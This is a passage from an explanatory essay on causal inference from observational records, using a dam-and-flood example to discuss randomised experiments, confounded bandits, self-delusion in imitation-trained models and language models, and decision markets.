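The evidence from real records is less encouraging. Rhee used 44,894 patients from the stroke registry to train software that chooses among six drug strategies, then estimated how its choices would have compared with the physicians'. The score depended mainly on patients' disability three months later. With an added penalty for early deterioration, the software's choices appeared better than the physicians' by the equivalent of about 0.06 points on a seven-level disability scale (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.4.

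But disability at three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and severity also influences treatment. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome from facts other than the treatment, and scored the software only on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to about 0.015 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). When Rhee used disability after one year, an apparent advantage of 0.08 points disappeared.

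The E-value did not reveal this problem because it concerns unrecorded factors, and severity was in the records. Rhee also calculated it in a non-standard way, from the estimate divided by its standard error, so it rises as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the effect is tiny. The correction may have removed some real benefit too, up to 27% by Rhee's cautious estimate, but restoring that would still leave a very small advantage. There may also have been little to gain, because more than 80% of the patients with an irregular heartbeat that calls for anticoagulants were already receiving them. This also limits the variation to learn from.

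## What do randomised choices and experiments add?

If the dam's log cannot show what a standing order would do, the owners can let a coin decide the gate's position for a while. The policy P(x | u) is then one half in every kind of weather, and Bayes' rule gives

P(u | x) = 0.5 · P(u) / 0.5 = P(u)

The flood rates in the new log are therefore 9.6% and 20%, as with an operator who ignores the weather, and P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)). This argument holds whether u is a landslide, a request to lower the reservoir, or anything else that affects floods but that nobody thought to record. The only requirement is that the operator follow the coin. If he overrules it on the worst nights, the choices in the log again depend on his private information.

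The coin takes time, though. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the owners need about this many days in each gate position:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 20% and 9.6%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.087) / 0.0108, or about 180 days in each position and about a year in total.

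Randomising with the coin also causes more floods, because the coin keeps the gate shut on half of the stormy days, while the operator keeps it shut on a tenth of them. The valley floods on 14.8% of days under the coin instead of 12.6%, or about eight extra floods over the 360 days. If the owners then order the gate open for good, the flood rate falls to 9.6%, which makes up for the eight extra floods in about nine months.

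### Marking the randomised cases

Suppose the owners can use the coin on only 5% of days, and nobody records which days those were. Over 10,000 days, the operator chooses to open the gate on 2,470 days, 699 of which have floods, and the coin toss leads to it being opened on another 250, 24 of which have floods. A predictor trained on the merged log learns a flood rate after opening of 723 / 2,720, or 26.6%, barely below the original 28.3%. The rate after keeping the gate shut rises only from 7.0% to 7.5%. The owners would have to use the coin on about 63% of days before an open gate stopped looking harmful.

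The remedy is to add a flag, a column marking the days on which the coin decided. The flag records whether Pearl's switch is set to "idle" or "do(x)". A predictor given the flag can learn 9.6% and 20% for the marked days and 28.3% and 7.0% for the rest. The engineer asks his question with the flag on, and the farmer asks with it off to learn what the operator's choice reveals. For a language model, a sentence saying that a shop chose its prices at random might serve as the flag.

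Training gives only a weak reward for using the flag. With 5% of days randomised, a predictor that ignores the flag scores about 46 nats worse over 10,000 days than one that uses it. This difference is small compared with the 850-nat gap between the operator's numbers and the interventional ones on the original log.

Leaving out the flag also harms software that runs its own experiments. In a *bandit* problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated a problem with two arms whose true success rates were 18% and 82%. The person in the records always matched the arm to a hidden condition, so both arms appeared to succeed 90% of the time. A learner that counted 500 of these records as its own trials did much worse than one that started with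 no data.

Adding more trials corrects the bias from human-chosen data only slowly. In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues pooled a learner's own trials with 5,000 records from their clinic example, in which the better treatment appears never to work. After 10,000 rounds, the learner's estimates still favoured the worse treatment.

### Correcting a model fitted to records

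A year of coin tosses is enough to estimate the average effect of opening the gate but not how the effect varies with the season, the river level and a dozen other facts. The log has far more days to learn such detail from, although confounding distorts it. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, combine the two in three steps:

1. Fit a model to the records that gives the apparent effect of the choice for each kind of case, confounding included.
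2. For each case in the experiment, compute a crude estimate of the effect. With a fair coin, this is twice the outcome if the coin chose the treatment and minus twice the outcome if it didn't. Single estimates are wildly off, but their average is right.
3. Fit a simple function of the recorded facts, such as a straight line, to the gap between the crude estimates and the model's answers, and add it to the model.

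In the simplest version, the function is a constant. In the dam's log, opening the gate appears to raise the risk of a flood by 21.3 percentage points. The coin flips show that opening it actually lowers the risk by 10.4 points, so the correction is −31.7 points. The experiment has to determine only a few numbers, because the rest can be estimated from the records.

The method assumes that the confounding, unlike the effect itself, has a simple form that also holds for cases outside the experiment. This is weaker than assuming no confounding, which is the special case where the correction is zero. But the method can fail badly if the choosers' habits change. For example, the operator who makes room for snowmelt every spring opens the gate on 80% of calm days then, but on only 5% of calm days in summer. An experiment held only in summer would give a correction of −36.6 points. Adding this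 to the log's apparent effect in spring, −3.0 points, would give −39.6 points. That is impossible, because the valley floods on only 20% of days with the gate shut.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on first-grade test scores for 4,218 pupils in Tennessee, which in 1985 began assigning pupils at random to small classes (13 to 17 pupils) or regular ones (22 to 25). They used between 10% and 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils as the experimental data. To turn the remaining pupils into confounded records, they deleted the better-scoring half of those in small classes, which made small classes look worse than they were. They also hid where the pupils lived. The corrected model consistently estimated the effect more accurately than models fitted to either data set alone. However, the researchers introduced the bias themselves, and people's real choices may distort a comparison in ways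 that a straight line fits less well.

### Records as limits on trial and error

Bounds computed from records can also reduce the number of trials a bandit learner needs. A common rule is to pick, in each round, the arm with the highest plausible payoff given the results so far. An arm with few trials has a wide plausible range, so the learner keeps returning to it. Zhang and Bareinboim cap each arm's plausible payoff at the upper bound from the records. If a bad arm's cap is below the best arm's true payoff, the learner soon stops trying the bad arm.

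Bareinboim and colleagues tested a version of this with 5,000 records. When the arms' true payoffs were 40% and 10%, the records put a cap of 30% on the worse arm's payoff, and the learner settled on the better arm almost immediately. When the true payoffs were 40% and 30%, the cap was 50%, and the learner did about as well as one without records. They also prove that using the cap cannot worsen the guaranteed limit on the learner's total losses. With a useful cap on the worse of two arms, that limit does not grow with the number of rounds, whereas otherwise it grows with the logarithm of that number.

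The dam's owners would gain nothing from this. Their log implies that keeping the gate permanently shut would lead to floods on at least 5.2% of days. This bound is below the true rate of 9.6% with the gate open, so the log does not rule out that keeping the gate shut is better. *Transfer Learning with Partially Observable Offline Data via Causal Bounds* (Gong, You and Zhang, 2023) extends the approach to learners that see part of the relevant context.

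### One model for both kinds of data

Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, train a single model on all the data, with the flag as an input. The model contains a hidden variable, and its equations for that variable and for the outcome are the same whether or not the flag is on. Only the policy differs, since the choice may depend on the hidden variable when the flag is off but not when it is on. At the dam, the model would describe the river and climate the same way for the records and for the days when a coin decided, and the operator would appear only in the equation for unflagged choices.

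Their example is a door with two buttons and a light. Button A opens the door when the light is red, which it is 60% of the time, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person should therefore always press A. Suppose that person watches somebody with normal sight, who presses A on 90% of red lights and 40% of green ones. In these records, A opens the door 77% of the time and B 80%, so B looks slightly better. From the records, the colour-blind person can work out only that always pressing A would open the door between 54% and 84% of the time, and always pressing B between 24% and 94%. They then try each button ten times, and by bad luck each opens the door five times. The two buttons look equally good in the trials alone, but 50% is below the lower bound for A. The combined estimate for A therefore rises to 54%, which is higher than the estimate for B.

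Gasse and colleagues simulated this door and a harder game with 512 recorded episodes and varying numbers of trials. In the harder game, the player can give up some reward to listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. When the person in the records was good but fallible, the combined model became accurate after fewer trials than a model that ignored the records or one that left out the flag.

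The flag did not always help. When the person in the records acted at random, leaving it out worked slightly better, because there was no confounding to remove and the combined model had to learn this from the data. When that person never opened the right door, the unflagged model learned to avoid opening doors. At first this scored better than the combined model's riskier choices, even though the combined model's predictions were more accurate.

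The method needs a hidden variable with enough possible values, and models with such a variable are hard to train. Gasse and colleagues used small tables of probabilities rather than large networks.

### What randomising throws away

Choosing by coin toss removes the operator's private information from the log, and that information may be valuable. Suppose again that the water lost by opening the gate is worth 10 points of flood risk. In the experiment, opening the gate cuts the risk by 10.4 points on average, so always opening it is better than always keeping it shut by 0.4 points a day. This average hides a large difference between days, which appears when the log's floods are subtracted from the experiment's. On the days when the operator would keep the gate shut, opening it would give a flood rate of (9.6 − 0.26 × 28.3) / 0.74, or 3.0%. The same calculation for a shut gate completes the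 table.

| What the operator would choose | Floods, gate open | Floods, gate shut | Cut in risk from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 28.3% | 56.9% | 28.6 points |
| Shut | 3.0% | 7.0% | 4.0 points |

Opening the gate is worth the water only on days when the operator would open it anyway. Leaving the decision to him gains 0.26 × (28.6 − 10), or 4.8 points a day, which is twelve times the gain from the best standing order. An owner who relied on the experiment alone would choose the standing order instead.

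A person's choices can also be worth recording because their judgement is reliably bad. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a greedy casino with two slot machines. The owners have learned that gamblers' choice of machine depends on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking, although the gamblers don't realise this. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The machines sense both conditions and adjust the odds.

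| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler prefers | Chance of winning there | Chance on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Steady | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Customers at a casino with two slot machines win 15% of the time on either machine when they choose which one to play. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors pay randomly chosen customers to play randomly assigned machines. Each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time in this test, and the casino passes. The inspectors have measured P(y | do(x)) correctly, but customers who choose their own machines still win only 15% of the time. Neither rate differs between the machines, so neither gives a reason to prefer one. Standard bandit software in effect estimates the inspectors' rate, so it does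 no better than choosing at random.

Players do best if they notice which machine they are about to play and then play the other, which pays out 45% of the time. An experimenter can discover this by asking each person which machine they intend to play, recording the answer, and only then assigning a machine at random. The results fill a table with one row for each intended machine and one column for each machine played. People in ordinary records played the machine they intended, so those records already give the payoffs for the cells where the two match, and the experiment only has to fill in the rest.

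Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated three learners over 1,000 plays and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. They also tested a second casino, in which machine 1 looks better in the records (40% against 15%) but machine 2 looks better under randomisation (37.5% against 35%). The best plan there is also always to switch. The table shows how many fewer wins each learner averaged than a player who always knew the better machine.

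| Learner | Greedy casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores intentions | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Uses intentions | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Uses intentions and starts from records | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their later introduction that the best policy using the intended choice is never worse than the best one ignoring it, because a policy given the intended choice can always disregard it. The two best policies do equally well if nothing hidden affects both the choice and the outcome.

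With two options and both kinds of data, nobody has to ask what people intended, because subtraction recovers the missing cells, as it did at the dam. In the casino, (30 − 0.5 × 15) / 0.5 gives the 45%, so the inspectors could have found the trick by comparing their result with what customers win. With three or more options, subtraction gives only an average over the people who intended something else, so the experimenter has to record each person's intention. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (2017) combines records of other people's choices, randomised trials and results sorted by intention in a single learner.

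All of this assumes that people's stated intentions match what they would have done. A doctor who knows that a computer will draw the treatment may give less thought to her own recommendation, and a gambler who has learned to distrust his first impulse may no longer have the same impulse. A person must also keep supplying intentions for as long as the policy is in use. Bareinboim and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance, and describe a planning method for systems that can consult a person only a limited number of times.

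### Where experiments run out

Few owners would let a coin toss keep the gate shut in a storm, when the chance of a flood is 80%. If they let the operator decide on stormy days and toss the coin only on calm ones, the experiment shows that opening the gate cuts the risk by 3 points on calm days, but it doesn't measure the 40-point cut in storms. Ethical limits often leave such gaps, because people are least willing to randomise where they think the choice matters most.

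Some records contain unplanned experiments. Kallus and colleagues mention patients for whom a strict rule based on recorded facts decides the treatment, and others for whom doctors have no evidence either way, so the treatment depends on who happens to be on duty. An analyst can flag such cases as if the treatment had been assigned at random, but has to be confident that the doctors had no reason for their choices.

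Experiments on rare outcomes would have to be too large to run. If opening the gate halved the risk of a dam failure from 1 in 1,000 days to 1 in 2,000, the experiment would need about 47,000 days in each gate position by the sample-size formula, or more than 250 years in total. Any dam failures during the experiment would also be irreversible.

People may behave differently once they know that a choice is randomised. Kallus and colleagues' method assumes that taking part in a study does not itself change how people respond to a treatment. The farmer who moves his cattle when he sees the gate open may leave them where they are once he hears that a coin toss now decides, because an open gate is no longer a sign of a storm. The experiment would still measure the gate's effect on floods correctly. But if the outcome were drowned cattle, it would measure the gate's effect when farmers no longer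 treat an open gate as a warning.

A result from one place may not hold in another either. Choosing the gate position by coin flip balances the weather between the two positions, but the next valley may have different weather. If storms there come on 10% of days, the same gate on the same kind of river cuts the risk by 6.7 points rather than 10.4, which is no longer worth the water. If the experimental log includes the weather, an analyst can reweight it to match the new climate. Liao and colleagues generalise this step by separating the mechanisms that stay the same between settings from those that change. They warn that simulators and controlled experiments may leave out mechanisms that matter in real use. Kallus and colleagues cite the Women's Health Initiative, in which a trial of hormone replacement therapy contradicted a large observational study. Confounding may explain the disagreement,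 but the two studies also covered different groups of women.

An experiment also covers only the choices that were randomised. Madapathi trained models of simulated systems on 10,000 steps, and in about half of them he set one variable to a random value. He then asked a planner to choose among actions that set two variables at once, which never happened in training. The planner used each model to reject actions that looked unsafe. He scored the rate of safety violations on a scale where 0 is the rate with a perfect simulator and 1 is the rate for a planner that assumes actions change nothing. On systems of ten variables, a model with a separate equation for each variable scored 0.18, and the best model without that structure scored 0.28. On systems of twenty variables, the scores were 0.40 and 0.54. The structure helped only when the model worked directly with the observed variables. When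 a structured model had to learn its own internal variables, it did worse than the models without the structure.

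## What changes when a machine makes the choice, or its forecast decides it?

Suppose the dam's owners replace the operator with software trained on his log. Each morning the software estimates how likely he would have been to open the gate, and opens it with that probability. It has no weather report, so it opens the gate as often as he did, on 26% of days, but picks those days at random. The valley then floods on 17.3% of days (0.26 × 9.6% + 0.74 × 20%), compared with 12.6% under the operator.

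Its forecasts are wrong too. After opening the gate itself, it still gives a flood risk of 28.3%, although its own choices are not evidence about the weather and the risk is now 9.6%. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use the term *self-delusion* for this error, in which a model takes its own actions as evidence about the world.

### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the box that holds it. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

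A model trained on these records predicts the expert well. It gives each box a 1/2 probability of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it gives a probability of 1 that the prize is inside. Suppose the model now makes the choice itself, picking box 1 at random and adding this to its history as if the expert had done it. The model again gives the prize a probability of 1, because in the records the expert opened box 1 only when they knew the prize was there. It would do the same after picking box 2, although the true probability is 1/2 in both cases.

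Write θ for the box with the prize, a for the box opened and o for what was inside. The model's belief about θ after opening a box can take two forms, where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to sum to one:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The first line is right when the expert chose the box. When the model chose it without knowing θ, the expert's policy P(a | θ) drops out, as the operator's did at the dam. The contents of the box count as evidence in both lines. If the model finds the frog, the first line gives zero for both boxes, because no expert in the records opened the wrong box.

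### A losing arm that looks better with every loss

The error does more damage when choices repeat, because each one affects the next. Ortega and colleagues simulated a five-armed bandit. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The researchers gave a model all these figures, but not which arm is best, and had it imitate the expert for 20 rounds.

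If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull alone multiplies the odds that this arm is best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A win then multiplies those odds by 3, and a loss divides them by 3.

| Result of the pull | Own action counted as evidence | Own action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Win | odds × 18 | odds × 3 |
| Loss | odds × 2 | odds ÷ 3 |

A model that counts its own actions as evidence becomes more confident in an arm after pulling it, even when the pull loses. If the model starts with no knowledge, one losing pull raises its probability that the arm is best from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%. Such a model can settle on a bad arm early and keep choosing it despite further losses.

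Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs for each method, and the results fit this. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on the best arm in one run, pulled the same bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds in another, and pulled a different bad arm in 14 of 20 rounds in the third. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried several arms in all three runs and then settled on the best one. Three runs per method only illustrate the pattern, but the odds in the table explain it.

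The correct procedure is equivalent to *Thompson sampling*, a method for bandit problems. It draws a guess about the hidden fact from the current beliefs, then acts as the expert would if the guess were true.

### Teaching with an expert present

In these examples the model has the expert's policy and the rules of the game. Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a network that starts with neither. This method requires an expert who is available during training and knows the hidden fact in each practice task.

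The network predicts each observation, such as the contents of a box, and training penalises it according to the probability it gave to what appeared. This is *factual teaching*. For actions, the network predicts what the expert would do, draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and training penalises the network according to the probability it gave to the expert's action, whatever the network did. This is *counterfactual teaching*, because nobody carries out the expert's action.

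At the dam, the software would operate the gate, and the operator would report each evening what he would have done. The software's training history would then include gate positions it chose itself, without a weather report. Like the owners' coin tosses, these positions carry no private information, so ordinary log loss now favours the interventional answer.

The method resembles DAgger, an older technique in which an expert corrects a student in situations that the student's own actions have led to. DAgger was meant for students that imitate imperfectly and drift into unfamiliar situations. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the expert has private information, the corrections remain necessary no matter how capable the student is or how large the data set.

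Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert. Suppose a training record shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the network samples box 2. The record doesn't show what was in box 2. Switching to a record in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 on that occasion. A data set with every possible sequence of actions and results would have the same problem.

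*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) proves that demonstrations can suffice in theory under further assumptions, namely that there are infinitely many demonstrations, each is infinitely long, and the expert keeps returning to the same situations. In the bandit example, length might help because someone who watched the fallible expert for thousands of rounds would see every arm's payout rate and could work out which was best. In practice, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), several methods developed since 2021 need an expert who can answer questions, a simulator, or both.

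### Is self-delusion a kind of confounding?

In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion unrelated to confounding in observational data. The two problems do differ. The model in the bandit example has a complete causal description of the game, including the hidden fact, and goes wrong only because it applies the wrong update to its own action. The engineer at the dam doesn't make that mistake, but his log doesn't record the weather.

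But both errors need a hidden fact that influenced the recorded choice, and both come from keeping the chooser's policy in a calculation where it no longer belongs. The two problems merge when a model has only demonstrations to learn from. The model then faces the same obstacle as the engineer, which Ortega and colleagues themselves attribute to a confounding factor in the data. Calling the problems unrelated is therefore too strong for a network trained on records of people, which is the case that matters most in practice.

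Self-delusion, like confounding, disappears if the observations include the fact that would otherwise be hidden. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many domains because the observations already show what the task is.

### Expecting someone else to make the later moves

A model that acts can go wrong even if the people in its records had no private information. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

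Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and we ask it to predict the first move of a player who goes on to win. Of the random players who start with a diamond, a quarter win, because they have to pick two more diamonds by luck. Of those who start with a heart, half win. The model therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would always win, because every winner who started that way played diamonds in the next two rounds, and the model would do the same.

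Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model's first move suits a player who will blunder later, but the model will make the later moves itself and won't blunder. Similarly, a flood forecast for opening the gate at noon may assume that the old operator will decide at six o'clock when to shut it.

Their remedy is to let the model play, retrain it on the games it wins, and repeat. In the card game, each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and the chance of winning rises from 67% to 94%. They prove that the process converges on an optimal policy if every action starts with a nonzero probability.

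They tested it on noughts and crosses. A small network learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played against random opponents, with a win scoring 1 and a draw 0.5. When the network moved first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts a fall only in the long run, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from greater coherence.

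In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) later changed the definition so that a policy can be coherent without being optimal. They proved that retraining still reduces incoherence and improves results. They also warned that when outcomes depend partly on chance, asking a model for the actions of winners makes it too optimistic, because winners were often lucky.

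At the dam, conditioning on success makes floods more frequent. The log has 8,744 days without a flood, and the gate was open on 1,864 of them, or 21.3%. Software told to act as the operator did on those days would open the gate less often than the initial 26%, and floods would rise from 17.3% of days to 17.8%. Retraining the software on its own record would then make it open the gate more often, because its choices don't depend on the weather. The odds of opening would grow by 13% per round, so it would take about 29 rounds for the software to open the gate on 90% of days.

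Retraining also reduces self-delusion, and unlike counterfactual teaching it needs no expert. Douglas and colleagues trained a network on games in which experts open a padlock by flipping 15 switches to match a code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game. The other five change, and only the experts know them. The network learned that the lock opens once the experts have finished flipping, so it wrongly predicted that its own guesses would open it too. After retraining on its own attempts, with the failures marked, the gap between its forecasts and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining could not supply the five changing digits.

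### Do language models delude themselves?

A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, using its earlier words as context. Most of the text it learned from came from people who knew things they didn't write down. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model uncertain about who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually have a reason, so the model treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and builds on its own guess. By Ortega and colleagues' argument, the model should treat the user's words as observations and its own as interventions, but a standard network receives both as the same kind of symbol.

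The evidence from real language models is indirect. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 models written histories of a ten-armed bandit in which one arm appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Training the smallest model by trial and error on rewards cut its rate from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high for longer ones.

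This looks like the run that pulled one bad arm 19 times, and practice on the model's own actions helped, as the theory predicts. But the histories came from random play, and the small model may just copy whatever is common in its context. Another result in the same work fits the theory more closely. When the small model was trained to imitate a standard bandit algorithm, it did about as well as the algorithm. The algorithm had no private information, since its choices followed from results the model could also see, so the model had nothing to be deluded about.

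To treat its own words as interventions, a model must first be able to tell them from text written by others. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model predicted the next word with more certainty when reading its own answer than when reading any other model's. Llama 3.1 showed no such difference before it was trained as an assistant. The assistant version could often also report when the researchers had written the start of its answer for it.

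So trained assistants recognise their own text to some extent, but this doesn't settle whether they discount it as evidence. Self-delusion would make a model more certain after reading its own words, but greater certainty can also be justified. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that assistants tend to settle on a topic before writing the first word, and a model that has decided what to write about has good reason to be surer of its next word.

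A direct test would show a language model demonstrations by an expert who has information hidden from the model, then let the model act. *LMAct* (2024), a benchmark in which language models imitate experts from long demonstrations, leaves out tasks with hidden information to avoid self-delusion.

A recent training method, *on-policy self-distillation*, comes close to such a setting. A model writes its own attempt at a problem, and a copy that has seen the solution shows how it would have continued at each step. This has the structure of counterfactual teaching, with the copy as the expert. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured the copy's advantage in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Starting from partial solutions that had gone wrong, the copy reached a correct answer in 77% of cases, and the model without the solution did so in 37%.

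The student can't learn to match a teacher whose choices depend on a solution the student can't see. The paper proves that the student can at best reproduce the teacher's average behaviour over the possible solutions, and predicts that training on such cases can make the student less certain. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, concludes that a teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees, and harmful if the student would have to memorise or presuppose it. For example, a teacher that knows the answer stops hesitating, and a student that copies this loses the habit of hesitating, which it still needs.

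### Markets whose prices make the decision

People can also hand a decision to forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price of a contract serves as a probability. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a *decision market* as a set of markets, one for each possible action, with a rule for choosing an action from the prices. The organiser refunds all trades in the markets for actions not taken. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the idea to an article he published in 1999. He calls it *futarchy* when a government uses it.

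Suppose the dam's owners open two markets on tomorrow's flood, one for each gate position, but leave the decision to the operator. Traders will price a flood at 28 cents if he opens the gate and 7 cents if he doesn't, because the bets in each market stand only if he chooses that gate position. Hanson himself pointed out in 2013 that if decision-makers know things traders don't, a decision can reveal that information, and the prices then include it.

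If the owners bind themselves to follow the prices, the operator's private information no longer affects the choice. The blogger Dynomight argued that the prices can still mislead, and gave an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The coin with the higher price when trading ends is flipped. Holders of its contracts receive $1 if it lands heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets their money back.

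Coin A is the better bet by one percentage point. But suppose traders expect to learn what kind of coin B is before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A and anyone who bought B will get a refund. A buyer of B at any price below $1 can gain and can't lose, so traders should bid B's price far above A's.

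In 2025, Bolton Bailey ran this market on the prediction site Manifold, with a rule that everyone would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. As Dynomight had predicted, traders bid B well above A, to about 90%, although they all knew A was more likely to land heads.

Defenders of decision markets replied that the final choice was still sound. A high early price costs nothing if the truth comes out before anyone acts on it, and a trader whose own bid would cause the flip has to live with the result. Dynomight accepted that in Bailey's market the prices were right at the close, and proposed a harder version. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading at once, and a 2 reveals what kind of coin B is. The two events are equally likely to come first, so the price p at which a buyer of B breaks even satisfies

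p = 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.41 × p

The last term is the refund, which the buyer receives if, before trading ends, the coin is found to always land tails. The solution is a price of 74 cents. If trading ends first, the organiser flips B at that price, but its chance of heads is 59%.

Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point because the coins are so similar. If B had only a 45% chance of being always heads, the same calculation would give a price of 62 cents, still above A's 60. The organiser would then choose B and lower the chance of heads by 15 points. The defence that prices lead to good choices therefore depends on the information arriving before the decision.

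Hanson agrees that the prices are badly biased in both of Dynomight's cases. He says this happens because traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. He has discussed this bias since 1999 and considers it avoidable. He thinks people with access to the decision-makers' information should be free to trade, and organisers should announce a decision just before making it. If the date is uncertain, he suggests running a market at each possible moment with "wait" as one of the options.

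At the dam, the operator would trade on his weather report until just before the gate moved. On a stormy night the prices would then be 40 and 80 cents, the same as if the log had recorded storms. This works if he is willing to trade on what he knows and nothing important comes to light after the last trade. But the essay *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders profit from betting on the conditions that accompany a policy, while the organisation is harmed when the policy itself is bad.

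### Leaving a few decisions to a lottery

Another remedy is to decide a small share of cases at random. Suppose the organiser runs many coin markets, picks 5% of them by lottery after trading ends, and flips a randomly chosen coin in each. Only bets on those flips count. In the other 95%, the organiser refunds every bet and flips the coin with the higher price. Whether a bet on coin B counts no longer depends on what kind of coin it is, so its fair price is 59 cents.

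Chen, Kash and co-authors proved in 2011 that a decision market must choose actions with some randomness to be *strictly proper*, meaning that forecasters do best only by reporting what they believe. As *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) states the theorem, a decision market is strictly proper if and only if every action has some chance of being taken.

Suppose forecasters take turns, and each earns the improvement in log loss over the previous forecast, but only for the coin that is flipped. Coin A stands at 60%, correctly, and coin B, this time an ordinary biased coin, at 50%. The last forecaster knows that B's true chance of heads is 57%. Reporting 57% earns nothing, because A still has the higher forecast and the organiser will flip it. Reporting 61% gets B flipped and earns 0.0065 nats on average, since 61% is slightly closer to the truth than 50%. The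 forecaster gains by lying, and the organiser flips the worse coin. If the only flips scored were those chosen by a lottery that could pick either coin, the honest report would earn more than the lie, an average of 0.0098 nats for each flip of B.

To keep the forecasts honest, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that the forecasts rate as worse. If the dam's owners let a lottery with even odds of open or shut set the gate on 5% of days, and kept it open on the rest, floods would rise only from 9.6% of days to about 9.9%. The forecasters would also have to risk more, because a bet that stands one time in twenty needs stakes twenty times as large to reward the same research.

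A company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive is unlikely to leave such a large, one-off decision to a lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* describes a possible alternative. If forecasters report simultaneously, without seeing one another's reports, none can be sure which action the combined forecast will favour. Under some technical conditions, this uncertainty gives them the same incentive to be honest as a lottery would, and the decision-maker can simply follow the forecasts.

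## Which question do language models answer when a prompt fixes a human choice?

Many companies and social scientists now use language models to stand in for people in experiments. A retailer might describe a shopper to a model, say that a bag of coffee costs $5, ask whether the shopper buys it, and then ask again with the price at $8. But "the price is $5" can mean either that the researcher set the price at $5 or that the shopper found it at $5 in a shop. Most text about prices describes the second case, because managers chose those prices with their shops, rivals and customers in mind.

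An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose half of all shoppers use cheap shops and half use expensive ones. Cheap shops charge $5 for the coffee on 90% of days and $8 on the rest, while expensive shops charge $8 on 90% of days and $5 on the rest. Rival brands also cost more in the expensive shops, so shoppers there are more willing to buy this coffee.

| Shop | Buy at $5 | Buy at $8 |
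|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 50% | 20% |
| Expensive | 80% | 50% |

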